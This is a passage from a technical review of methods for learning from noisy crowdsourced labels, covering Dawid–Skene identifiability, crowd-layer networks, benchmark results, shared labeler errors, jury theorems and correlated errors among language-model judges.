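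Allman and colleagues show that such failures are exceptional, because the parameter settings that violate the condition form a set of measure zero. Settings drawn at random from a continuous distribution would avoid this set with probability one. They call this generic identifiability. It explains why statisticians had used some of these models successfully for decades despite knowing that identification fails at some settings. The result is less reassuring when something systematic produces a violation, such as a camera angle from which vans and trucks look the same to every annotator. Settings that nearly violate the condition are also a problem, because distinguishing between neighboring solutions can take an enormous amount of data.

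The theorem also covers larger teams, because several labelers can be merged into one whose label is the combination of their answers. For yes-or-no labels and K hidden classes, 2⌈log₂ K⌉ + 1 labelers suffice generically, where the brackets mean rounding up. This gives three labelers for two classes and five for three or four. Goodman's example has three classes and four labelers, one fewer than the formula gives.

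### Working from pairs of labelers

Three-way frequencies are hard to estimate. With ten classes, each trio of labelers has 1,000 possible label combinations, and in large projects few items may carry labels from the same three people. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (Ibrahim, Kargas and colleagues, 2019) uses only tables of how often two labelers give each pair of labels. A single table never has a unique explanation, so the method combines the tables from many pairs and adds a condition on the labelers.

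In its ideal form, the condition requires every class to have a specialist, a labeler who gives that class's label to every item in the class and to no others. Suppose S is the specialist for trucks. Every item that S labels "truck" is then a truck, so the frequencies of another labeler B's labels on those items match the "truck" row of B's confusion matrix.

Nobody has to know in advance who the specialists are. For each label from each of B's colleagues, the algorithm builds a profile of how B labeled the same items. Each profile is a weighted average of the rows of B's matrix, with weights that depend on the true classes of those items. The profiles therefore lie within a shape whose corners are the rows, and the specialists' profiles are at the corners. The algorithm finds the specialists' profiles one at a time, by picking the profile that differs most from those already picked.

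Ibrahim and colleagues prove that near-specialists also work, with an error that grows as the specialists get worse. The error can be large for a rare class. In the table of 1,000 frames, A is nine times as likely to mark "person" when a person is present as when nobody is, but 31% of A's "person" marks are wrong because most frames are empty. Treating A as a specialist would put B's hit rate at 160/260, or 62%, instead of the true 80%.

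A second theorem in the same paper replaces exact specialists with a weaker requirement on how widely the rows of the labelers' matrices spread out. Two separate groups of labelers must each meet this requirement. Ibrahim and Fu (2021), in *Crowdsourcing via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation and Provable Symmetric Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, call this restrictive because each group must contain near-specialists for all classes. They show that one set of specialists among all the labelers is enough if the tables for pairs who never labeled the same items can be filled in from the other pairs.

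With only two classes, the weaker requirement becomes as strict as the first. There must be a labeler who never marks a person who isn't there and another who never misses one. The three-labeler example, where solutions range from 16% to 40%, shows why. Raising the assumed share of people lowers every labeler's estimated false-alarm rate, and lowering that share raises every estimated hit rate. The share can't move in either direction only when one labeler's false-alarm rate is already 0 and another's hit rate is already 1.

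Pairwise estimates can also give EM a better start. In one of Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments, trained classifiers each labeled a random fifth of the items in a four-class dataset. Dawid–Skene's EM got 66.6% of the items wrong when it started from majority vote and 13.4% wrong when it started from the pairwise estimates. Majority vote itself got 19.8% wrong. Both EM runs used the same model and labels, so the 66.6% error rate reflects a failure to find a good solution and does not show that the labels lacked the necessary information.

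### Testing conditional independence

The derivation for three labelers assumed conditional independence at every step. Medical researchers face the same issue when they estimate the accuracy of diagnostic tests without a reliable reference. *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007) derives the three-test formulas and concludes that they "clearly have no basis" when the assumption fails. With three labelers, the model estimates seven unknowns from seven numbers, which leaves no data to check the assumption, so the model can fit perfectly even when its estimates are wrong.

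A fourth labeler, D, leaves six numbers over. Since every covariance is now a product of one factor per labeler, the following products must be equal:

Cov(A, B) · Cov(C, D) = Cov(A, C) · Cov(B, D) = Cov(A, D) · Cov(B, C)

*Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (2013) uses the same structure to rank labelers by accuracy. Jaffe, Fetaya and colleagues use departures from this structure to find groups of labelers whose errors are correlated in *Unsupervised Ensemble Learning with Dependent Classifiers* (2015). They tested the method on predictions from a contest in which more than 100 programs looked for mutations in DNA. On a dataset whose true answers the organizers had released, the method found strong dependencies similar to those calculated from the answers.

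Small teams of labelers are harder to check. If a fourth labeler, D, with b = 0.5 is added to the three-labeler example, the three products of covariances (AB × CD, AC × BD and AD × BC) all equal 0.049. If A and B then copy from each other and their covariance rises from 0.31 to 0.40, the first product rises to 0.064 and the other two do not change. An excess covariance between C and D would have the same effect, so this check cannot identify which pair has the excess.

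Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones found this kind of confusion in simulations reported in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* (2024). They generated 504,000 datasets with four tests, of which only the first two were dependent, and fitted a model that assumed independence. Standard checks detected a problem in 65% to 74% of the fits, but they flagged the dependent pair only 10% to 12% of the time and the independent third and fourth tests 50% to 65% of the time. The model also overstated the hit rates of the dependent tests, by 9 percentage points at the median and almost 40 in the worst cases, because it treated their agreement as evidence of accuracy.

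With four labelers, adding a dependence term for each of the six pairs in each class brings back the counting problem, because there are then 21 unknowns and only 15 numbers to estimate them from. Adding labelers helps less than this count suggests. *Latent Class Analysis*, an article on tests for the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, reports that with ten or fewer tests it is typically very difficult to tell two common forms of dependence apart, even though they lead to substantially different estimates of accuracy. Knowing how the labelers work is more useful. In simulations reported in *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy* (Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues, 2026), models that included the correct dependent pairs did much better than those that assumed independence. When the pairs were unknown, a method that includes every pair and shrinks the weaker terms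 worked reasonably well if the dependence affected only one class, but often failed to converge in more complex cases.

These checks cannot detect dependence shared by all labelers. If every labeler responds to the same two-valued variable that differs from the true class, such as a shared belief, the products stay equal and the model fits, no matter how many labelers there are.

### Testing the number of classes and constant error rates

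Allman and colleagues assume the number of hidden classes is known. Suppose yes-or-no labelers face three kinds of item, but the model allows only two. The labels will not reveal the mistake if there are three labelers, but they can if there are four or more, because a mixture of three kinds of item generally produces label patterns that no mixture of two can match. However, the misfit looks like dependence between labelers, and the labels may not show which explanation is right. If the model allows too many classes, it can split a real class into two identical ones in any proportion without changing the fit.

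The last premise is that each labeler's error rates are the same for all items of a class. If they vary, the covariance between two labelers' labels within a class equals the covariance of their error rates across its items. If A is worse at night and B is worse in rain, and the two conditions are unrelated, that covariance is zero and the model recovers each labeler's average rates. If the same items are hard for both, the estimates can be biased. *Understanding the effects of conditional dependence in research studies* (2016) finds that, for pairs of medical tests, this bias is generally small even when the shared influence is moderate. The dependence is greatest when items fall into two types and the type strongly affects both tests.

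The person behind the van comes close to that extreme. Whether such variation shows in the labels depends on the marking rates. If labelers marked half of the hidden people, there would be three kinds of frame, with rates of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and four labelers with enough frames would reveal that two classes do not fit. But they mark hidden people at the same rate as empty frames, so only two kinds of frame are distinguishable. The labels determine that frames with a hidden person and empty frames together make up 76% of the data, but not that the first group is 6% and the second 70%.

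## Vision networks trained with a model of labeler error

Dawid–Skene and related methods estimate the class of an image from its labels, but a perception system has to classify images that nobody has labeled. One solution is to run Dawid–Skene and then train a network on the estimated classes; the methods in this section combine the two steps. A network f(x) outputs the probability that each class is the true class of an image x, and each labeler's confusion matrix turns those probabilities into a prediction of that labeler's answer. Training adjusts the network and the matrices together so that the predictions fit the labels. Afterwards, engineers discard the matrices and use only f.

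### Adding a classifier to Dawid–Skene

Raykar, Yu and colleagues (2010), in *Learning From Crowds*, made this change for systems that help radiologists find cancer. In Dawid and Skene's likelihood, every item has the same class prior πₖ. Raykar and colleagues replaced it with the classifier's output for that item:

likelihood = Πᵢ Σₖ fₖ(xᵢ) Πₘ θₘ(k, Lᵢₘ)

EM still fits the model. The E-step combines the classifier's output with the labels using Bayes' rule, and the M-step updates the confusion matrices and retrains the classifier on the resulting class probabilities.

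The classifier's prediction therefore serves as one more vote. Suppose a labeler with a hit rate of 0.9 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1 marks "person" on two images. Each label multiplies the odds of a person by 9, so the labels alone cannot distinguish the two cases. If the classifier gives the first image a probability of 0.02, the combined probability is only 0.16, and the label is probably a mistake. If the classifier gives the second image 0.6, the combined probability is 0.93.

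Raykar and colleagues tested the method on 2,115 regions from mammograms, labelled by five simulated radiologists, two experts and three novices. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a random malignant region scores higher than a random benign one. The classifier reached an AUC of 0.913, compared with 0.882 after training on majority votes and 0.915 after training on biopsy results. Joint training also beat the two-step approach, with an AUC of 0.905 compared with 0.884. These conditions favoured the method because the simulated radiologists made errors exactly as the model assumes.

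### The crowd layer

EM is awkward with deep networks because each M-step involves training the network. Rodrigues and Pereira (2017), in *Deep Learning from Crowds*, found that one EM round per pass through the data usually worked, but the best schedule varied between datasets. Their alternative, the crowd layer, adds the labelers' matrices to the network as a final layer and trains both together by ordinary gradient descent.

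Let A_m be labeler m's confusion matrix, now with one column per true class, so that it can multiply the network's output. The predicted label probabilities are A_m f(x), and the loss is

loss = −Σ log [A_m f(x)]_L

where the sum runs over all labels in the dataset and the subscript L picks out the probability of the label that the labeler gave. For example, if f(x) gives "person" a probability of 0.7 and the labeler has a hit rate of 0.9 and a false-alarm rate of 0.2, the predicted probability of the label "person" is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. The review *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) uses the name coupled cross-entropy for this loss, since all the labelers' predictions depend on the same f.

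The matrices also control how much the network learns from each labeler. If a labeler's answers do not depend on the class, all columns of their matrix are equal, so the prediction of their labels is the same whatever f outputs, and those labels have no effect on the network. If a labeler regularly labels cats as dogs, their matrix accounts for the error so that f does not learn it.

The original crowd layer multiplies f(x) by an unrestricted matrix, whose entries need not be probabilities, and rescales the result into probabilities. Rodrigues and Pereira start each matrix as the identity, which favours solutions where each label corresponds to the class it names. They warn that if the layer has too many parameters, the network's output may stop being an estimate of the true class.

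They first tried the method on 25,000 photographs of cats and dogs, using half for training. One of their five simulated labelers answered at random, and another labeled 80% of cats as dogs. The network got 80.3% of test images right with the crowd layer and 80.2% with EM. It got 76.8% right when trained on Dawid–Skene's estimates, 71.4% when trained on majority votes and 84.9% when trained on the true labels.

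### Two explanations of the same labels

The crowd layer's loss sums over classes separately for each labeler, so it depends on how often each labeler gives each label to images of a certain kind, but not on whether two labelers agree on the same image. Raykar and colleagues' likelihood also depends on how often labelers agree, because it multiplies their probabilities within each class before summing over classes.

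This makes the solution ambiguous. In the running example, labelers mark "person" on 90% of frames with a person in plain sight and on 10% of the other frames, and two explanations fit these rates equally well.

| | Explanation 1 | Explanation 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Network's probability of "person", person in plain sight | 1 | 0.9 |
| Network's probability of "person", nobody visible | 0 | 0.1 |
| Labelers' hit rate | 0.9 | 1 |
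| Labelers' false-alarm rate | 0.1 | 0 |

In explanation 2, the labelers never err, and the network outputs the frequency of each label. Ordinary training on the raw labels gives the same result, so a crowd layer that converges to this solution offers no improvement. If each frame had two labels, Raykar and colleagues' likelihood would rule this explanation out, because perfect labelers never disagree and these labelers disagree on 18% of frames. The coupled loss does not distinguish between the two explanations.

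In general, replacing every A_m with A_m Q and f(x) with Q⁻¹f(x), for any invertible matrix Q, leaves every prediction unchanged because Q and its inverse cancel in the product. The replacement is a real alternative as long as all the new entries and outputs are still valid probabilities. In this example, the Q that turns explanation 1 into explanation 2 has 1.125 on its diagonal and −0.125 elsewhere.

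### Penalizing apparent accuracy

Tanno, Saeedi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning From Noisy Labels By Regularized Estimation Of Annotator Confusion*, choose between the explanations by adding a penalty to the loss:

penalty = λ Σₘ trace(A_m)

The trace is the sum of the diagonal entries, which are the probabilities of a correct label for each class. Penalizing the trace helps because the wrong explanations make labelers look too accurate. In the example, the trace is 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8 under explanation 1 and 2 under explanation 2, so the penalty favours explanation 1.

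In the proof for one labeler, A is the labeler's true matrix, Â is an estimate that fits the labels, and P is the network's own confusion matrix, so ÂP = A. Each diagonal entry of A is therefore a weighted average of one row of Â. If each diagonal entry of Â is the largest in its row, the average cannot exceed it, so the trace of Â is at least as large as that of A. The traces are equal only when P is the identity, meaning the network makes no mistakes. With several labelers, the same argument applies to their average matrix.

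The argument requires that labelers, on average, give each label more often to items of its own class than to items of any other class. With two classes, this means that the average hit rate exceeds the average false-alarm rate. The image must also determine the true class with certainty, an assumption that *Learning Confident Classifiers in the Presence of Label Noise* (2023) states explicitly. Suppose instead that the probability of a person being present, given the image, ranges from 0.05 to 0.95. Labelers with a hit rate of 0.9 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1 would then mark "person" on 86% of images at the top of that range and 14% of images at the bottom. Training with the penalty would push the network's outputs to 1 and 0 and give estimated hit and false-alarm rates of 0.86 and 0.14. The network would be overconfident, and the estimates would understate the labelers' accuracy.

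Tanno and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with four simulated labelers who were right 45% of the time on average. With one label per photograph, an ordinary network classified 36.0% of test images correctly and theirs classified 77.7% correctly. Without the trace penalty, their network still reached 76.3%, so nearly all of the gain came from the matrices. The penalty did improve the estimates of the matrices.

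### Anchor images and class specialists

*Deep Learning from Crowdsourced Labels* (Ibrahim, Nguyen and Fu, 2023) shows that the ambiguity disappears without any penalty if the data contain anchor images and class specialists. An anchor image is one whose class is certain, so the correct f(x) is 1 for that class and 0 for the others. A class specialist, as in the pairwise method of the previous section, is a labeler who uses one class's label without error.

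An alternative solution replaces A_m with A_m Q and f(x) with Q⁻¹f(x). For an anchor image of class k, the alternative network outputs column k of Q⁻¹, which has no negative entries because the outputs are probabilities. For a specialist in class k, row k of A_m Q is row k of Q, so that row has no negative entries either. If every class has both an anchor image and a specialist, neither Q nor Q⁻¹ has any negative entries. The only such matrices whose columns add up to one are those that reorder the classes, so the solution is determined except for which class is which.

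Explanation 2 remains possible because the running example has anchor images but no specialists. Adding one labeler who makes no errors would rule it out, because Q would raise that labeler's hit rate to 1.125, above the maximum of 1.

Anchors and specialists do not have to be perfect. Ibrahim, Nguyen and Fu prove an error bound that shrinks as labels accumulate, down to a level set by how far the best anchors and specialists are from perfect. The result doesn't require conditional independence. They call this surprising, but it follows from the form of the loss, which doesn't use agreement between labelers and so cannot be skewed by it. The result still assumes that each labeler's error rates are the same for all images of a class.

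If only one ingredient is available, a reward added to the training objective can replace the other. With diverse images but no specialists, Ibrahim and colleagues reward network outputs that spread out as widely as possible, using a determinant to measure the spread. With specialists but no clear images, they reward matrices that separate the classes as sharply as possible. The two rewards have opposite effects. In the example, the first selects explanation 1 and the second selects explanation 2. As a rule of thumb, they suggest spreading the outputs when there are many images and sharpening the matrices when there are many labelers but few images.

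An experiment with handwritten digits shows how much the ambiguity can reduce accuracy. The labelers were five weak classifiers, each trained on 100 to 500 examples, and each labeled a random tenth of 10,000 images. The table gives the accuracy on test images, whose correct digits did not depend on these labelers.

| Training method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Majority vote, then network | 83.1 |
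| Original crowd layer | 53.1 |
| Matrices of probabilities, no penalty | 60.3 |
| Trace penalty | 64.5 |
| Reward for sharp matrices | 82.4 |
| Reward for spread-out outputs | 87.2 |

Three of the five methods that modeled labeler error did far worse than majority vote, which ignores it. Only the reward suited to having many images and no specialists gave a clear gain.

### Error rates that depend on the image

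All these methods use the same matrix for a given labeler on every image. Labelers mark a person at the same rate in frames with a hidden person as in empty frames. If the matrices are fixed and invertible, the network can match those rates only by giving the same output for both kinds of frame, so it still learns to ignore the lidar.

A similar difficulty arises in medical image segmentation, where the task is to assign a class to every pixel, for example to outline a tumor. An annotator who draws outlines too wide makes mistakes at the tumor's edge but hardly any at its center, so a single matrix describes that annotator poorly. *Disentangling Human Error from the Ground Truth in Segmentation of Medical Images* (2020) uses a second network to estimate, from the image, a separate matrix for each annotator at each pixel. The tests included two datasets with five simulated annotators, so the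 true outlines were known.

This flexibility makes the ambiguity much worse. With four classes, each matrix has 12 free entries, but an annotator gives each pixel only one label. A classification model with image-dependent matrices has the same problem. If 10% of the labels on hidden-person frames are "person", it could be that the frame is empty and the false-alarm rate is 10%, or equally that someone is there and the hit rate on such frames is 10%. *Learning Confident Classifiers in the Presence of Label Noise* notes that infinitely many combinations of matrix and class probabilities maximize the likelihood.

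Both papers narrow the choice with an additional penalty and an assumption about the average annotator. The segmentation method keeps the trace penalty and assumes that, at each pixel, the annotators' average matrix has a larger entry for a label when that label is correct than when any other class is correct. *Learning Confident Classifiers* makes a similar assumption and adds penalties that favour confident outputs. In one test with 20% random label noise, its two variants scored 84.2 and 84.0, compared with 82.9 for the trace penalty.

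The assumption fails for the person behind the van. The labelers' hit rate on such an image equals their false-alarm rate, so the correct entry is no larger than the other. These models can describe labelers who get worse as the evidence weakens, but the assumption used to select a solution requires labelers to have some evidence.

Wullschleger and colleagues use fewer parameters by giving each image a difficulty instead of a full matrix. They adapted models from item response theory, the statistics of school tests. In the simplest version, a labeler with ability θ labels an image of difficulty β correctly with probability σ(θ − β), where σ is the S-shaped function used in GLAD. Unlike GLAD, this model allows a good labeler to be wrong most of the time on a hard image. A difficulty 2.2 above the labeler's ability gives an accuracy of 10%, the figure for hidden-person frames. But an easy empty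 frame that labelers get right 90% of the time produces the same labels. Wullschleger and colleagues start the fit from majority vote, which would favour the explanation that the frame is empty.

### Results on LabelMe

LabelMe is the standard test with real labelers. It contains 2,688 photographs of eight kinds of scene, such as "street", "highway" and "inside city". Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, labeled 1,000 of them. Each photograph received about 2.5 labels on average, and the workers' average accuracy was 69.2%. Rodrigues and Pereira tested on the rest, and Ibrahim and colleagues later repeated the comparison with newer methods. The scores are percentages of test photographs classified correctly.

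| Training method | Rodrigues and Pereira | Ibrahim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, then network | 76.7 | 79.6 |
| Dawid–Skene, then network | 80.8 | 78.3 |
| Network trained with EM | 82.7 | – |
| Crowd layer | 83.2 | 81.4 |
| Trace penalty | – | 80.9 |
| Reward for spread-out outputs | – | 85.9 |
| Network trained on reference labels | 90.0 | – |

In the later study, the crowd layer's lead over majority vote shrank from 6.4 points to 1.8, and Dawid–Skene went from clearly better than majority vote to slightly worse. Training details can evidently matter as much as the choice of error model.

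Neither paper says who assigned the reference labels. Since a photograph of a city street could reasonably be labeled either "street" or "inside city", some of the crowd's errors may reflect a different understanding of the categories. If so, a higher score partly means that the network has learned the reference labelers' convention.

### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

The largest recent comparison is by Herde, Lührs and colleagues (2025), in *crowd-hpo*, who tested 13 methods on 35 variants of five datasets with real human labels. They tried 50 settings per method, such as learning rates and penalty strengths. Majority vote consistently ranked last. Three methods did well however the settings were chosen:

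- Ibrahim and colleagues' reward for spread-out outputs;
- coin-net, which combines a similar reward with an allowance for outliers;
- annot-mix, which trains on blends of images and of their labels.

Tuning changed the ranking of many other methods. On a set of news articles, the crowd layer ranked first with default settings and fifth after tuning, while another method rose from ninth to first. Across all datasets, the trace penalty did poorly with default settings but much better once tuned. Differences in tuning may explain some of the conflicting results in earlier papers.

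Settings areeasiest to choose by measuring a model against true labels, which real projects don't have. Herde and colleagues found that noisy labels worked almost as well as true ones for choosing settings, but they cite earlier work in which noisy validation data was misleading when the errors were systematic. If all labelers miss the same people, the model that best predicts their labels will miss those people too, and its settings will be chosen.

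In November 2026, Wullschleger and colleagues compared the main methods on newer data, without tuning the methods. The table shows the trained networks' F1 scores, averaged over ten runs. CoNAL adds a confusion matrix that all labelers share. The two difficulty models are the most flexible of the item response models. One is part of the loss, like a crowd layer, and the other only puts easier images first in training.

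| Training method | Dopanim | CIFAR10H | CIFAR10N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, then network | 79.8 | 88.5 | 91.4 |
| Dawid–Skene, then network | 81.9 | 88.4 | 90.5 |
| Crowd layer | 70.8 | 83.7 | 91.7 |
| CoNAL | 80.5 | 90.2 | 92.7 |
| annot-mix | 81.4 | 91.8 | 93.1 |
| Difficulty model in the loss | 77.9 | 92.1 | 91.8 |
| Difficulty model for training order | 82.5 | 84.2 | 91.8 |
| Network trained on reference labels | 90.9 | 88.9 | 93.3 |

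No method performs best on every dataset. *LARP* (2025) reports that the first label collected for each photograph in CIFAR10N is wrong 17.23% of the time. On that dataset, annot-mix closes nearly the whole gap to a network trained on reference labels. On Dopanim, a dataset of look-alike animals, the best method closes only about a quarter of the gap. The difficulty model in the loss does worse than majority vote there, perhaps because it treats all wrong species as equally likely. Wullschleger and colleagues made that simplification because training was unstable with the fitted error patterns.

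On CIFAR10H, several methods surprisingly beat the network trained on reference labels. Majority vote leaves almost no errors to remove here, so the benefit more likely comes from having many labels per photograph, which show which photographs are ambiguous, information that a single correct label lacks. Training directly on the share of votes for each class scored 90.9. A higher score in this column therefore does not mean that a method recovered more of the true classes.

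The networks' probabilities improved less than their answers. No method significantly improved both F1 and calibration. A network is well calibrated if, for instance, 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are correct. A planner that relies on these probabilities, like the one that fetches a bowl from a cabinet, needs good calibration as much as accuracy.

Most projects have far fewer labels than these datasets. *Meta-learning Representations for Learning from Multiple Annotators* (2025) presents a method for this case, which trains on many related tasks and then adapts to a new one with a handful of labeled examples. One test used only the 25 least accurate of CIFAR10H's 2,571 labelers. In another, the method worked well with 40 examples as long as many annotators had labeled them.

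Wullschleger and colleagues describe the reference labels in their datasets as confirmed by experts and independent of the crowd. That independence protects against carelessness in the crowd, but less against misleading images, because the CIFAR-10 classes also come from people's judgments of photographs. If a photograph misleads almost everyone, its reference label may be wrong too, and a network that repeats the mistake is scored as correct.

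### Tests against experts and biopsies

Tanno and colleagues also used their method to train a network to sort ultrasound images of the heart into six standard views. Six sonographers and two non-experts labeled 240,000 training images. The method distinguished the sonographers from the non-experts and showed that even the sonographers often confused two of the views, A3C and A5C.

Tanno and colleagues took the reference labels from the three most experienced sonographers and kept only images on which all three agreed. This removes many of the hardest images from the test. It also misses mistakes that the three share with less experienced colleagues. For example, if both groups sometimes confuse A3C and A5C for the same reason, some of those mistakes count as correct.

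For breast MRI, Raykar and colleagues had a better reference in the form of biopsy results. Four radiologists rated 75 lesions, and biopsies showed that 28 were malignant. A classifier using eight measurements of each lesion's shape reached an AUC of 0.828 when trained on majority votes and 0.879 when trained jointly with the error model. Training on the biopsy results gave 0.909. Because a biopsy examines tissue instead of the image, a cancer that looked harmless to all four radiologists would be treated as their error.

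The size of the gain is uncertain because there were only 75 lesions. The dataset also leaves out some shared mistakes, because a lesion that nobody finds suspicious is unlikely to be biopsied. Raykar and colleagues acknowledge that their independence assumption is not strictly true, since nearly all radiologists recognize an advanced cancer. They add that a biopsy does not always settle the diagnosis.

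Hanada and Futami show how to check a network's calibration when noisy labels are the only reference. They estimate each labeler's error rates, then correct the labels so that their average matches the true class frequency. The method assumes that these rates do not change with the network's score. On hidden-person frames the corrected labels average 0, as does the corrected network output in the first section, so a network that reports an empty road on all of those frames would pass the check.

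## Mistakes that all labelers share

In the running example, the Dawid–Skene model recovers what the labelers believe. It estimates that the class "person" covers 24% of frames, when the true figure is 30%, and that labelers are right 90% of the time. Collecting more labels cannot correct this. How much this matters in practice depends on how often labelers make the same mistake, which researchers have measured directly for AI judges and less directly for people.

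### Why labels alone cannot expose a false belief

The argument requires that labels depend on the state Y only through the labelers' common belief B. If we already know that the labelers believe the road is empty, learning that someone is behind the van does not change our prediction of their labels. The argument also requires that, given B, each labeler's slips are independent of everyone else's.

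Whether the first premise holds depends largely on how a project organizes its labeling. Nakamura (2025), in *Surrogate Representation Inference for Noisy Text and Image Annotations*, similarly assumes that other facts can affect how people code political speeches only through the text. Researchers can guarantee this by showing the coders only the text. Likewise, if labelers receive only a still image, the lidar data and the person behind the van can affect their labels only through that image.

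Together, the premises give the probability of any combination of labels on a frame:

P(L₁, …, L_J) = Σ_b P(B = b) Πⱼ P(Lⱼ | B = b)

This is the Dawid–Skene likelihood for one item, with the belief as the hidden class, so the model fits the labels perfectly. With three or more labelers, the only other solution that fits is the same one with the class names swapped, so more data only brings the estimates closer to the belief.

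The state does not appear in the formula, so the labels place no limit on how often the belief is false. Three different worlds would produce exactly the same labels:

| World | Frames with a person | Share of people that one labeler marks | Dawid–Skene estimate of frames with a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody is ever hidden | 24% | 90% | 24% |
| Running example | 30% | 74% | 24% |
| Half of the apparently empty frames hide someone | 62% | 41% | 24% |

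Any test that uses only the labels, including the covariance checks for conditional independence, is equally likely to flag a problem in each of the three worlds. Adding the image and lidar data to the model does not help, because this only replaces P(B) with P(B | x), which still does not include the state. Models such as CARE and JABER add a second hidden variable for shared error, but using them still requires a reason to identify one of the variables with the state.

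Assuming a single shared belief is a simplification, because people can reach different conclusions from the same image. The argument still works if we replace the belief with the image itself, as long as labelers judge each image independently of one another. The rate at which labelers mark a person might then take many values across images, and a model with two classes might fit badly. Even with unlimited labels, we could learn only how common each rate is, not how many of the frames at that rate contain a person.

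Nakamura's method uses repeated labels to correct coders' errors, but only errors that are unrelated to the true answer and to the content of the item. It also assumes that the text or image fully determines the true answer. The hidden-person example violates both conditions, because two identical images of a parked van can have different true answers. Nakamura's test of the condition on errors requires a small number of labels from the researchers themselves.

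### What additional labels add

Suppose every labeler enters "no person" for a frame. In the fitted model, each of these labels divides the odds of a person by nine, so after n labels the odds are (0.24/0.76) × (1/9)ⁿ. The true probability also has to count frames with a hidden person, which attract "no" labels just as often as empty frames do:

P(person | n "no" labels) = (0.24 × 0.1ⁿ + 0.06 × 0.9ⁿ) / (0.24 × 0.1ⁿ + 0.76 × 0.9ⁿ)

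| Number of labels, all "no person" | Chance of a person in the fitted model | True chance of a person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 30 | 1 in 9 |
| 3 | 1 in 2,300 | 1 in 13 |
| 5 | 1 in 187,000 | 1 in 13 |
| 10 | 1 in 11 billion | 1 in 13 |

The true chance levels off at 0.06/0.76, or 7.9%. The first few labels make it very unlikely that the labelers saw a person but gave the wrong label, and further labels can't reduce the remaining uncertainty. The fitted model keeps multiplying its estimate down with each label, and after five labels the estimate is almost 15,000 times too small.

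Knowing the labelers' real error rates would not solve the problem. Suppose an engineer checks a sample of frames and correctly finds that 30% contain a person, and that labelers mark a person in 74% of those frames and in 10% of empty ones. A Dawid–Skene model using these rates gives a chance of about 1 in 1,200 that a frame contains a person after five "no" labels, and 1 in 576,000 after ten. These estimates are too low for a hidden person because the model multiplies the rates as if each labeler had a separate chance of noticing them.

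### Juries that see the same evidence

Political theorists have studied the same problem in juries. Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785, assumes that each juror has the same probability, above one half, of being right, and that votes are independent given whether the defendant is guilty. Under these assumptions, the probability of a correct majority approaches 1 as the jury grows.

Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, object that jurors all hear the same evidence. If the wind has blown an innocent person's hair to the crime scene, the hair can mislead a hundred jurors as easily as twelve. In their model, the state (whether the defendant is guilty) affects the evidence and the evidence affects the votes, so votes are independent given the evidence but not given the state. The ideal vote for a body of evidence is the one a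 perfectly competent observer would cast without knowing the truth. Each juror matches it with a probability above one half.

Dietrich and List prove that as the jury grows, the probability that the majority matches the ideal vote approaches 1, so the probability that the majority is right approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading. In the running example, the evidence is the image, which is accurate for every empty frame but only 80% of the frames that contain a person. If M is the probability that a majority of labelers matches what the image shows, the majority marks a person in 0.8M + 0.2(1 − M) of the frames that contain one. The table compares this rate with the rate for equally accurate labelers who err independently.

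| Labelers | People marked by the majority, same image | People marked by the majority, independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.0% | 74.0% |
| 3 | 78.3% | 83.2% |
| 5 | 79.5% | 88.6% |
| 9 | 79.9% | 94.3% |
| No limit | 80% | 100% |

All the improvement in the middle column comes from visible people. For hidden people, adding labelers makes the result slightly worse, because a single labeler marks 10% of them by accident, while a majority of five marks fewer than 1%.

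Earlier work on juries considered other kinds of dependence, such as jurors who follow an opinion leader. In those models, if the votes are not too strongly correlated, the probability that the majority is right still approaches 1 as jurors are added, but more slowly. When jurors share evidence, that probability approaches a limit below 1.

This limit matters whenever a decision requires a certain level of confidence. Dietrich and List show that if the evidence can't establish guilt beyond reasonable doubt, a unanimous jury of ten million can't either. In the running example, unanimous "no person" labels can never make an empty road more than 92.1% certain. A driving system that requires 99% certainty could not reach it with any number of labelers looking at the same image.

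Their result still assumes that most jurors interpret the evidence correctly. That assumption is reasonable when the image lacks the information, but it fails when the information is there and most labelers overlook it. In that case, a larger panel is more likely to reach the wrong answer.

### How many independent votes a panel is worth

Most real panels probably fall somewhere between fully independent errors and one shared belief. The effective number of votes, a measure that comes from survey statistics, expresses where a panel falls. Suppose each of n judges has an error variable that is 1 when the judge is wrong and 0 otherwise, with variance σ². If ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, the variance of the panel's average error is σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. For m independent judges it would be σ²/m. The two are equal when

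m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Each judge counts as a full vote when the judges' errors are uncorrelated, but if the errors have a fixed positive correlation ρ, the effective number of independent votes can never exceed 1/ρ, however many judges are added.

In the running example, one labeler is wrong on 14.8% of frames, and two labelers are both wrong on 5.8%, compared with 2.2% if their errors were independent. The correlation between their errors is therefore ρ = 0.29, so nine labelers are equivalent to 2.7 independent ones, and a panel of any size is equivalent to at most 3.5. This effective number is an average over all frames, so it does not show that additional labelers are fully useful for correcting slips but do not help find hidden people. Calculating it requires the true answers, because ρ measures the correlation between errors, not between labels.

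### Shared errors among AI judges

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this measure to nine language models from seven model families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each of the 1,000 test items had labels from 100 people, and the majority label served as the correct answer.

The nine models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes their votes equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), but if their errors were independent, the expected number would be less than one. On 29 of the 51, they all gave the same wrong answer. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, almost the same as the best single model's 71.8%. In a simulation where the models kept their individual error patterns but voted independently, the majority was right about 94% of the time.

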